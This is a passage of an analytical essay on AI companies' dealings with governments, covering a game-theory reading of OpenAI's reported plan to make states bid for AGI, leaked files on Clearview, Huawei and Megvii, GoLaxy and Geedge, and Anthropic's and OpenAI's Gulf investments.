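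A seller can also use the same fear on a single government by telling it that its rival has already paid. According to Landymore's summary of The New Yorker's account, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials from 2017 on that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When asked for a source, he said he had "heard things". One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. If an American official believed the claim, the choice in the table would be between −2 and −5.

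### Where the model could fail

In the table, AGI's only value is the advantage it gives over a rival. If it also brought each buyer benefits worth 4 that didn't depend on the rival, such as better medicine, both governments would come out 2 ahead by paying. The deal would then be an ordinary purchase, and neither would have reason to wish that both had refused. OpenAI's founders expected AGI to bring enormous benefits, so Brockman could sincerely have seen the sale this way.

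AGI could also leave everyone worse off, for example by making war more likely between two governments that both had it. If this added more than 3 to each side's losses, a government whose rival had already paid would do better to refuse, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

The model also assumes that the two governments choose once and can't make a binding agreement. If they could agree to refuse, and check that the other had done so, both could stay at 0. Hedley's proposal for an international regime was meant to make such agreements possible. Brockman's reported idea would have worked only without them, so OpenAI would have had a financial reason to hope that Hedley's diplomacy failed.

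The weakest assumption is that OpenAI could carry out its threat. In 2017 it had no AGI, and a government could have funded another laboratory or started its own. Because OpenAI was American, the US government could also have used export controls to stop it from selling to the Russian or Chinese government. If US officials were confident of that, they would have had little reason to pay OpenAI for protection.

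Economists had already studied how a seller can profit from this kind of fear. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller with a single object and several buyers, each of whom suffers if a rival gets it. The seller can collect money even from buyers who don't get the object, by threatening to sell it to their rivals. If the harm to the other buyers is large compared with what the object is worth to the buyer who gets it, the seller makes the most money by charging all the buyers and keeping the object.

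To see why, suppose the object is worth 1 to each of two buyers, and each loses 5 if the other gets it. A buyer would pay at most 6 for the object, 1 to own it and 5 to keep it from the other. But each buyer would pay up to 5 for a promise that nobody gets it, so the seller can collect 10 from the two of them without selling it.

Jehiel and colleagues had in mind Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million toward dismantling them. Russia is thought to have canceled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. This was arguably good for everyone, since the weapons didn't spread. But Ukraine was paid to get rid of a danger it had inherited, whereas OpenAI would have been raising money to create one. The model also applies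 only if the seller can commit to the terms of the sale and buyers can't avoid the harm by staying away.

### The OpenAI Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles rather than its legal founding document. OpenAI wrote that the Charter reflected a strategy it had refined over the previous two years. Those two years included its discussions of making governments compete to fund it.

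In the Charter's best-known promise, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that, as AGI came close, developers would end up in "a competitive race" that left them too little time to make it safe. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

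Brockman's plan didn't break this promise. He proposed it before OpenAI published the Charter, and the promise covers competition between AI developers, not between the governments that might pay them. But the plan is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise. Governments that had paid because they feared each other would probably press OpenAI to deliver quickly. They would also object if it stopped to help another project, since they might well have counted on getting AGI before their rivals.

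The clause committing OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power" fits the case better. An auction with a single winner would have concentrated power about as much as any sale could. Selling to all five nuclear powers would have spread it more widely, and Brockman could have defended this as fairer. But it would still have excluded nearly every other country and supplied two governments that their citizens can't remove.

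OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the promise to stop racing, alongside the cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. But the promise doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI who could decide that another project qualified, or require OpenAI to step aside if it disagreed.

The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, though the Charter was still on the company's website in June. OpenAI has kept the commitment about power in another form. The first principle in the policy agenda it published that month is to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" (OpenAI, 2026).

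## Surveillance and propaganda AI sold to repressive states

OpenAI never sold AGI to Russia or China, but other companies have built AI for repressive governments or given them access to it. Some of those companies' internal documents are now public. Clearview AI, an American company, let state bodies in the Gulf use its facial recognition software. Huawei and Megvii, both Chinese, tested software that raised an alarm when it recognized a face as belonging to an ethnic minority. GoLaxy offered the Chinese state AI-written propaganda, and Geedge Networks exported a national internet firewall. Geedge's files describe a completed sale in the most detail, including how the customer runs the product.

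### Clearview's public and private customer lists

Clearview, a New York startup, compares a photo of a face with more than 3 billion images copied from social media and other websites so that users can identify strangers. In February 2020 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said on television that the tool was "strictly for law enforcement". He also said the company was "focused on doing business in USA and Canada".

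In a November 2019 presentation to police in North Miami Beach, Clearview advertised a "rapid international expansion", with a map of 22 countries that it had entered or planned to enter, including the UAE, Qatar and Singapore. The map is genuine, since Haskins and Mac obtained it through a public-records request for *Clearview AI Wants To Sell Its Facial Recognition Software To Authoritarian Regimes*. But it is a sales document, and the same presentation misrepresented Clearview's role in two New York investigations. Ton-That confirmed only that the company had relationships with two countries on the map.

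In February 2020 an anonymous source gave BuzzFeed News Clearview's own log of its users, which was much better evidence. People at 2,228 organizations in 27 countries had opened accounts and run nearly 500,000 searches. In Saudi Arabia, Clearview had just given access to the Thakaa Center, an AI research center in Riyadh that works for a government ministry. In the UAE, the users were a police child-protection center and Mubadala, the state-owned fund that later helped launch MGX. Mubadala had run more than 100 searches.

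Neither Thakaa nor Mubadala is a police force or is in North America. Clearview had also given accounts to more than 200 companies. The department store Macy's was a paying customer and had run over 6,000 searches.

Most of these organizations were trial users rather than paying customers. Their free trials typically lasted 30 days, and some managers did not know that their staff had signed up. BuzzFeed News reported how many searches each organization ran but not whom it searched for. The child-protection center may well have been looking for abused children, as Interpol's officers were, but a similar reason is less obvious for an investment fund.

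BuzzFeed News authenticated the log, and several organizations on it, including Interpol, confirmed their trials. Clearview told Fortune (2020) that hackers had stolen its entire client list. Its lawyer said the information contained "numerous inaccuracies" but didn't identify any.

Ton-That had made one promise about foreign governments, telling PBS that Clearview would never sell to countries "adverse to the US", such as China, Iran and North Korea. The log contains nothing that breaks this promise. It depended on whether a government was hostile to the United States, not on how it treated its own people, so it did not rule out Saudi Arabia or the UAE. When PBS asked about countries where being gay is a crime, Ton-That said again that the company was focused on the United States and Canada.

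### The Uyghur alarm that Huawei and Megvii tested

Huawei makes telecommunications equipment, and Megvii makes facial-recognition software. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by the video surveillance research firm IPVM, described a test report, dated January 8, 2018, on how the two companies' products worked together. Huawei had marked the report confidential but posted it on its own European website, where anyone could find it through Google, so IPVM didn't need a leaker. Huawei deleted the report shortly after IPVM asked for comment.

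Huawei and Megvii were testing whether their products worked together. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage and cloud platform, and Megvii supplied the recognition software. The testers recorded whether each of dozens of "basic functions" worked. Megvii's software passed on one called "Uyghur alert", and also on determining a person's ethnicity. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority concentrated in Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has detained them in large numbers. An alarm could have flagged a passer-by for the police, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*, which carries the opening of The Washington Post's story on the test report.

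A pass means the alert ran on Huawei's equipment. It doesn't measure accuracy, such as how often the software mistakes a Kazakh for a Uyghur, and the report doesn't mention any place where the police had installed the system. But someone had to train the software to pick out Uyghurs before anyone could test it, and listing this among the basic functions suggests that the companies expected customers to want it. IPVM had separately identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used Uyghur-detection software of some kind.

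Huawei told the Post that the document was authentic, according to BioEdge's *China uses AI to create facial recognition surveillance of Uyghurs*. Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application and that it provided only general-purpose products. Yet Huawei offered a Megvii face-recognition product in its online marketplace and told buyers that the two companies had completed a joint compatibility test. IPVM couldn't tell whether that was the same test. Megvii said that its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and wouldn't discuss the document on the record. The companies' statements don't explain who made the function they tested.

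Huawei and Megvii had both published ethical commitments. Huawei cited its membership of the United Nations Global Compact, in which companies pledge to respect human rights. In the prospectus for a share offering that failed in 2019, Megvii had named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of its AI ethics committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had declined the invitation before the committee met.

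### What GoLaxy's files say about AI propaganda

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to PDFs in Mandarin. They were 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with nearly 1,000 employees, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein's colleague Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin, was skeptical at first. The two later published the files in an online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can check their interpretation.

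The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) gave the most careful account of the contents. GoLaxy told the public that it collected data and analyzed public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government. In the files it claimed that it could also change public opinion, using what it called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The system was meant to work in three steps:

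1. Collect posts and user data in bulk, including 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, as well as posts from X and Facebook.
2. Build profiles of individuals and track the arguments they make.
3. Generate replies suited to each target and post them through invented people.

GoLaxy wrote that it had profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and tracked more than 2,000 other American public figures. It also described its campaigns. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, GoLaxy identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed messages that played down opposition to the law. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policies. In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's election, it recommended messages to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters.

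These are good reasons to think GoLaxy ran influence campaigns, but weak evidence that it used AI to run them. The Times could not establish from the files whether GoLaxy used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically. Most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and the Hong Kong law came more than two years before ChatGPT, so people probably wrote much of that material. The Times learned from GoLaxy's website that the company uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, in its public platform.

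In a guest essay for the Times, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy "is already undertaking such operations". Their university was more cautious, writing in *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) that the company had "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The cautious wording fits the files better, because GoLaxy's claim that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects" reads like a sales pitch, and the company had reason to exaggerate.

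There is little evidence that the campaigns worked. The fake accounts didn't save China's Covid policy, which the government abandoned after protests. Experts disagree about the effect in Taiwan, where the party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency but came out weaker. Former American officials saw no sign that GoLaxy had run operations in the United States.

The files are probably genuine. They seem to have come from an employee angry about pay and working conditions. Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. GoLaxy called the Times' information "misinformation", denied doing any work related to Hong Kong, and said it was independent of any government body. But GoLaxy had named the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, as its founder on its website, and it removed references to its national-security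 work from the site after the Times contacted it.

GoLaxy also has many competitors. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) used procurement records and company websites to show that many Chinese firms sell services for monitoring and manipulating public opinion, mostly for use inside China.

### How Geedge's firewall filters and traces people

Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge Networks in 2018. On September 11, 2025, the activist group Enlace Hacktivista released 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge and MESA, a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Software packages make up 463 of those gibibytes, according to *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026). The rest includes about 60 gibibytes of source code and nearly 50 of internal documents and project records.

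InterSecLab, a digital-security research group, had already studied more than 100,000 of the documents. It found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one other country it couldn't identify. It also found that Geedge was developing similar systems in Xinjiang and other parts of China.

Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, inspects internet traffic as it passes through a provider's network. Most web pages are now encrypted, so the gateway can't simply read them. But a browser usually sends the website's name unencrypted when it opens a connection. A firewall can cut the connection if this name is on a list of banned sites. It can also slow a service until people stop using it.

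People get around such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another server and hides the site they are visiting. Geedge also looks for VPNs. Its engineers collected lists of their servers and took apart VPN apps to find the addresses the apps used. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes how security agencies can search for a VPN's users and turn the results into new blocking or monitoring rules.

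The tracing goes well beyond VPNs. OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools* quotes InterSecLab's list of features, which includes following mobile subscribers' locations in real time, analyzing traffic around a protest, and giving individuals reputation scores based on what they do online. The system can also insert malware into a user's traffic. A government that buys it could find out who tried to read a banned page, much as Google's Dragonfly prototype would have linked searches to phone numbers.

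AI plays a fairly small part in this censorship. According to a summary of InterSecLab's findings by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, the blocking relies on a mixture of packet inspection, active probing (contacting a suspicious server to see how it responds), fixed rules and machine-learning classifiers. The classifiers estimate whether an encrypted connection belongs to a VPN from details that encryption doesn't hide, such as the size and timing of the packets. This helps a censor catch new VPN servers that aren't on any list, but a government could block most of what it wanted without the classifiers.

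According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), Geedge employees managed customers' systems remotely from China after installation, and the company shared data about those countries' internet users with students at MESA, a Chinese state laboratory. The customer governments thus gave both organizations access to their citizens' data.

The technical evidence for this leak is unusually strong. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* describes how researchers built a working copy of the gateway from the leaked code and found quirks that can identify it or similar systems in use. Sheffey and colleagues took 6.9 million web domains from the files and tested them from inside several countries. Pakistan blocked 113,796 of them and Myanmar 3,131. They did not assume that Geedge's customers had blocked every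 domain in the files, because engineers record domains for many reasons and a failed connection doesn't show whose equipment blocked it.

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), the result of a year-long investigation, found that the country's firewall first used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and that Geedge, a Chinese company, replaced Sandvine after 2023. The change fits a common argument for selling to repressive governments, which is that a Chinese company will step in if a Western one refuses. But Sandvine had already helped to build the system.

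Geedge's own supply chain also included European technology. Thales, a French supplier, said it had "nothing to do with the surveillance function" of the product, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). The Huawei test similarly ran on Nvidia chips, though nobody has shown that Nvidia knew about the Uyghur alarm.

### What the disclosures cost the companies

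Clearview faced the most serious consequences, though mainly for how it collected its photos. Apple removed Clearview's app within days of the customer list becoming public. European privacy regulators later fined the company for collecting images of people's faces without a legal basis, with fines that included €20 million in Italy in 2022 and €30.5 million in the Netherlands in 2024. In 2022, Clearview also settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois privacy law and agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States. The settlement made part of Ton-That's "strictly for law enforcement" claim legally binding, but it did not protect anyone a foreign government might search for.

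Megvii's main punishment came before the test report surfaced, when the US government put it under export restrictions in October 2019 for its part in the repression of Uyghurs. In December 2021 the Treasury added it to a list of companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy. Huawei was already under American sanctions for other reasons, and Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Urge US Agencies to Rein In Huawei’s American Unit* (March 2026) still called it blacklisted. The test report did some damage to Huawei's reputation in Europe. The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal within three days, and a communications executive at Huawei's Danish branch resigned because he couldn't explain the alarm.

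No government appears to have sanctioned GoLaxy or Geedge over the leaked files, although one of GoLaxy's investors, the supercomputer maker Sugon, was already on the US export blacklist. Neither company seems to have promised to turn away repressive customers, and neither depends on shoppers or celebrities who might leave in protest. GoLaxy's customers include the security agencies that the files embarrassed. The leak may have done Geedge practical harm, because people who make tools for evading censorship can now study its source code.

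## Anthropic's memo on taking Gulf money

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had taken a public position on authoritarian governments, unlike Geedge and GoLaxy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that democracies should decide how powerful AI enters the world, and the company reportedly refused Saudi money in 2024. In July 2025, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The message leaked, and state-backed funds from both countries have since invested in the company.

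### What Anthropic had said

Amodei, who had thought about leaving OpenAI over the idea of selling AGI to Russia and China, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies "need to be able to set the terms" for powerful AI (quoted in Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He argued that they needed this power both to keep authoritarian governments from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He also proposed that a coalition of democracies keep the lead by controlling the supply of advanced chips, then share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support.

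Amodei was writing about which governments should control powerful AI. He made no promise about who could own shares in the companies that build it, so taking Gulf money didn't break his word. But readers of the essay could fairly have expected Anthropic to be choosier about its shareholders than its rivals were.

Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money came closer to a commitment. Kurko, citing CNBC, says the company refused on national-security grounds. The question arose because FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, owned about 8% of Anthropic and had to sell its stake. (Kurko mistakenly says Anthropic owned a stake in FTX.) But Anthropic never published the refusal as a rule, and it didn't keep out every Gulf government. The largest buyer in the first FTX sale was a subsidiary of Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund, which paid about $500 million. Hussain Sajwani, a private property developer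 from Dubai, spent another $50 million, as he recalled in Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

An Emirati state fund had bought into Anthropic more than a year before the memo, but the payment went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, not to Anthropic. The company therefore had an Emirati shareholder but had not come to rely on Emirati money. In 2025, Amodei proposed that it start relying on that money.

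### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei posted the message on Slack. He writes long, blunt messages to staff, and another one, about OpenAI, leaked in 2026. WIRED obtained this one and other outlets quoted from it, so the public knows it through extracts that journalists chose. About six weeks later, Anthropic announced an investment from Qatar, which is good evidence that the extracts are accurate.

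He began by writing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without access to it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay on the frontier, among the few developers of the most capable models. Investors had valued all of Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March.

The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported that he admitted the money would enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it", he wrote. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

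He was right about that principle, but it is a much easier one to reject than the one Anthropic had reportedly acted on in 2024. Anthropic hadn't turned down the Saudis because a bad person might profit. It had cited national security, which is a worry about what an investor might do with its position. Amodei did address that worry as well, by setting limits on what Anthropic would accept:

- The investments had to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors would gain no "leverage" over the company.
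- Anthropic would not build data centers in the region, because Amodei thought it "dangerous" to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware.
- It could sell Claude there. Tangermann, in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic…*, quotes him calling this a "pure positive" as long as the company built no data centers and enforced its usage policy.

Outsiders can check the limit on data centers fairly easily, because a building that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide, but they can hardly check whether Anthropic enforces its usage policy against Gulf customers. Anthropic itself may not see all misuse. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For those customers,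 Anthropic may have to depend partly on the cloud company to spot misuse.

Amodei doubted that the first limit would hold. The "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give a fund "some soft power", he wrote, and make other requests harder to resist later. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums "without agreeing to some of these other things". His critics have raised this objection too.

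He blamed the situation on a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He thought that the United States had failed to prevent this and that Anthropic was now "stuck with it as an individual company". The best Anthropic could do, he thought, was make up some of the disadvantage while "remaining less objectionable" than the others.

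Amodei also predicted a "comms headache" and complained that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy". Anthropic could have published nearly all of this, apart from the insults to journalists. Its press releases gave only the investors' names and the amounts raised, so their readers could learn that Qatar had invested but not that Amodei was worried about what Gulf investors might ask for next.

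### The Gulf funds' investments

In September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital the company had previously ignored. MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm, was one of several co-leads of the February 2026 round. Both funds joined the May 2026 round without leading it, and MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

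| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Gulf state investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
| November 2026 (public offering) | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | MGX |

The figures for Qatar's fund come from Darasha, who put its assets at more than $580 billion. Most of the figures for MGX come from Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Varghese notes that MGX already owned some of Anthropic before February but doesn't explain how it got the shares.

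Critics have said much less about GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that co-led the February round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) named the other leader as Coatue, an American investment firm. V-Dem has long classed Singapore as an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House calls it Partly Free. If critics object to money from any government that voters can't remove, they should at least mention GIC, which had a bigger role in that round than MGX. People who object only to the Gulf states presumably care about something more specific, such as how harshly a government treats its critics.

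### What the share-sale filing adds

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to disclose the risks they face and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of their voting shares. MGX's stake in Anthropic is probably well under that. Varghese reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg News the fund had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading. Anthropic was then worth about $1.7 trillion, so the gain equals roughly 1.2% of the company. The full stake is somewhat larger because it also includes what MGX originally paid.

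Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, states that the Class A shares on sale would carry one vote each. MGX bought shares in the offering, so it must have acquired some votes, and its investment is no longer literally "purely financial". Those votes give MGX almost no influence, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and a separate trust elects most of the board.

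Anthropic's most relevant warning about investors concerns American companies. In the final prospectus, Lichtenberg reports, Anthropic told buyers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, all in non-voting shares, so Anthropic's lawyers evidently think an investor can have influence without a vote. Part of the warning also applies to MGX, since it owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI and invests heavily in data centers.

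### How much influence a small stake buys

A fund's voting power in a company can differ greatly from the company's dependence on the fund's money. Suppose, for illustration, that MGX put $500 million into the February 2026 round. The real amount may differ, but Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that the fund was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars.

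At a valuation of $380 billion, $500 million buys about 0.13% of the company, but it supplies about 1.7% of a $30 billion round. The fund's share of the round is therefore almost 13 times its share of the company. This ratio is the same for an investment of any size, because it equals the valuation divided by the size of the round. It was about 14 for the September 2025 round and about 15 for the May 2026 round. Comparing Gulf stakes with the value of the whole company, as Anthropic's defenders might, understates their importance to its fundraising.

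Still, 1.7% of a round is a small share, and it may overstate MGX's bargaining power, which depends on whether other investors would supply the money. If Anthropic needs $30 billion and others have offered $40 billion, it can reach its target without MGX. But if they have offered only $29.5 billion, Anthropic needs MGX's $500 million to get there.

Anthropic seems to have been in a comfortable financial position in 2026. It set out to raise more than $20 billion in February and raised $30 billion. In November investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to a Bloomberg report that Pereira (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer*. An Emirati threat to withhold a few hundred million dollars would have carried little weight.

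Amodei wrote in July 2025, when the company was far smaller, and he had much larger sums in mind. If Gulf funds had supplied $10 billion of the $30 billion, they would have owned only 2.6% of Anthropic, but without them it would have lost a third of the round. Anthropic would then have thought hard before annoying them. Amodei described this danger to staff, and the company seems to have avoided it partly by raising so much money elsewhere.

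Contracts can also give investors leverage. Google holds non-voting shares in Anthropic but can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Nothing in the reporting suggests that MGX or Qatar's fund has a comparable arrangement.

Soft power would be much harder to detect than a contract term, because it works when a company anticipates what an investor wants. In November 2025 Anthropic publicly accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude to hack companies and government agencies. If its staff caught an Emirati agency doing the same, the executives deciding whether to name the agency would know that Emirati investors might join the next funding round. They might well name it anyway, but if they didn't, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

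### Whether restraint only helps rivals

Amodei justified taking the money by arguing that other companies would take it whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic refused, he argued, it would fall behind those companies and change nothing in the Gulf.

The first part is true. Fortune (2026) reported that Humain, the Saudi-backed AI company, put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Oman and the Saudi prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding had invested in xAI by the end of 2024. MGX had also invested in OpenAI repeatedly. Kurko points out that Elon Musk and Sam Altman accompanied President Trump on his Gulf tour in May 2025 and that nobody from Anthropic did.

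Each AI company now had reason to accept the governments' money because its rivals would. This put the companies in something like the prisoner's dilemma from OpenAI's 2017 discussions, with the roles reversed.

It is less clear that a refusal would have helped those rivals much, because MGX had enough money for all of them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion, $4 billion above its target, and was heading for more than $100 billion in assets. If Anthropic had turned down a few hundred million dollars, it would have made little difference to what OpenAI or xAI could raise.

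Whether Anthropic would have fallen behind depends on how badly it needed the money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Since it had not yet spent most of its investors' money, it could almost certainly have managed without the Gulf's share.

That is partly hindsight, because nobody at Anthropic could have known in July 2025 that its valuation would rise more than twentyfold in 16 months. Unspent money is also useful, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that can clearly pay. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. So the argument from competition was reasonable when Amodei made it, but it is a much weaker defense of MGX's purchases in 2026, when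 investors were competing to buy shares.

The argument also assumes that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. People at the company believe that a developer focused on safety can set an example for the others and learn things about advanced models that it couldn't learn if its own models lagged behind. Critics reply that Anthropic has mostly added another fast-moving competitor. Outsiders can't settle this from financial records, and OpenAI or xAI could use the same argument to defend its own Gulf money.

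Refusing Gulf money might have had some value as an example. If Anthropic had raised the same sums without Gulf governments, its rivals would have had a harder time arguing that they needed the money. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI now all have Gulf state investors, so none of them can show that a leading AI company can raise such sums without them.

Amodei would probably answer that one company's example can't stop a race to the bottom and that only a rule for every company can. He can consistently want such a rule and take the money until it exists, just as someone can favor higher taxes without sending the government extra. But the president was promoting Gulf deals in person at the time, and a company with Gulf investors has less reason to push for the rule.

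Amodei also admitted that dictators would benefit, and it is now public that MGX has gained $20 billion on paper. Abu Dhabi's rulers can eventually spend that money on whatever they like, including the data centers that Amodei called dangerous. MGX would have invested in something else if Anthropic had refused, but few other investments would have grown as fast.

### The charge of a double standard

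In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper on competition with China. The company wrote that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment" and described how the Chinese government was using AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and police ethnic minorities. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) responded that Anthropic had left out its own authoritarian part-owner, Abu Dhabi. He called this a double standard and a sign that the company was as ethically flexible as its competitors.

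Biddle overstates his case when he writes that Anthropic has "seldom publicly acknowledged" the Emirati stake. Anthropic listed MGX among the significant investors in its announcement of the May round, as Reddy (2026) reported in *MGX boosts investment in Anthropic with Series H participation* a week before Biddle's article. The company hasn't hidden who MGX is, but it doesn't discuss the fund in the same places where it discusses authoritarianism, which was Biddle's main complaint.

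Anthropic has a fair reply on the substance. The danger it described was an authoritarian government that controls powerful AI. MGX owns about 1% of Anthropic, and owning shares doesn't let a government run Claude, copy its weights or learn how to build it.

But that reply explains only why Anthropic takes Gulf money. Amodei also wanted to sell Claude in the Gulf, and the company treats authoritarian countries very differently when deciding where to sell. It had never offered Claude in China. In early September 2025, the same week it announced Qatar's investment, Anthropic also barred companies anywhere from using Claude if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another country where it doesn't offer its products. It said Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help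 China's military or train competing models. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

That sacrifice complicates the argument from competition. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore that lost access to Claude could try another supplier, so Anthropic's restraint stood to help its rivals there too. Anthropic accepted the loss anyway, so its leaders evidently think some restraint is worthwhile even when other companies don't join in. They have to explain why they didn't apply the same reasoning to Gulf money.

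The two policies agree about ownership. Anthropic's ban starts at 50%, so a firm that is 40% Chinese-owned can normally still buy Claude. By that standard, a Gulf fund with 1% of Anthropic doesn't control it. But Amodei worried that investors gain soft power with stakes well below 50%, and Anthropic's rule for customers doesn't account for that.

The common principle can't be a ban on dealing with authoritarian states. V-Dem classes China, the UAE and Qatar as closed autocracies, and Anthropic offers Claude in the UAE and Qatar. The principle also can't be that Anthropic will take authoritarian states' money but withhold its technology, because Amodei called selling the technology in the Gulf a pure positive.

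Both policies do fit the principle of keeping AI from governments that could use it to overtake the United States and its allies. China has its own advanced AI developers and a large military. The Gulf monarchies depend on American chips and protection, so Claude is unlikely to help them overpower a democracy. This position is coherent and arguably sensible. It is also close to the promise by Clearview's chief executive not to sell to countries "adverse to the US".

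The second aim in Amodei's essay was to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. The ban on Chinese-owned firms may help a little by making it harder for Chinese security agencies to get Claude. In the Gulf, preventing abuses depends almost entirely on Anthropic enforcing its usage policy, which bars many kinds of surveillance and censorship. That policy would prohibit a ministry in Abu Dhabi from using Claude to find dissidents, even though the ministry's government has a stake in Anthropic.

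## OpenAI's business with Abu Dhabi

OpenAI has gone further in the Gulf than Anthropic. Amodei wanted Gulf investment but ruled out building data centers there. OpenAI has an Abu Dhabi investor, is a partner in a huge data center project there, and supplies its models to the emirate's government. It has also worked on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government to use, and one person involved said the UAE hoped this version would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI has published promises about what it will change for a particular country, but the most relevant promise doesn't cover products made for governments.

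### The partnership since 2023

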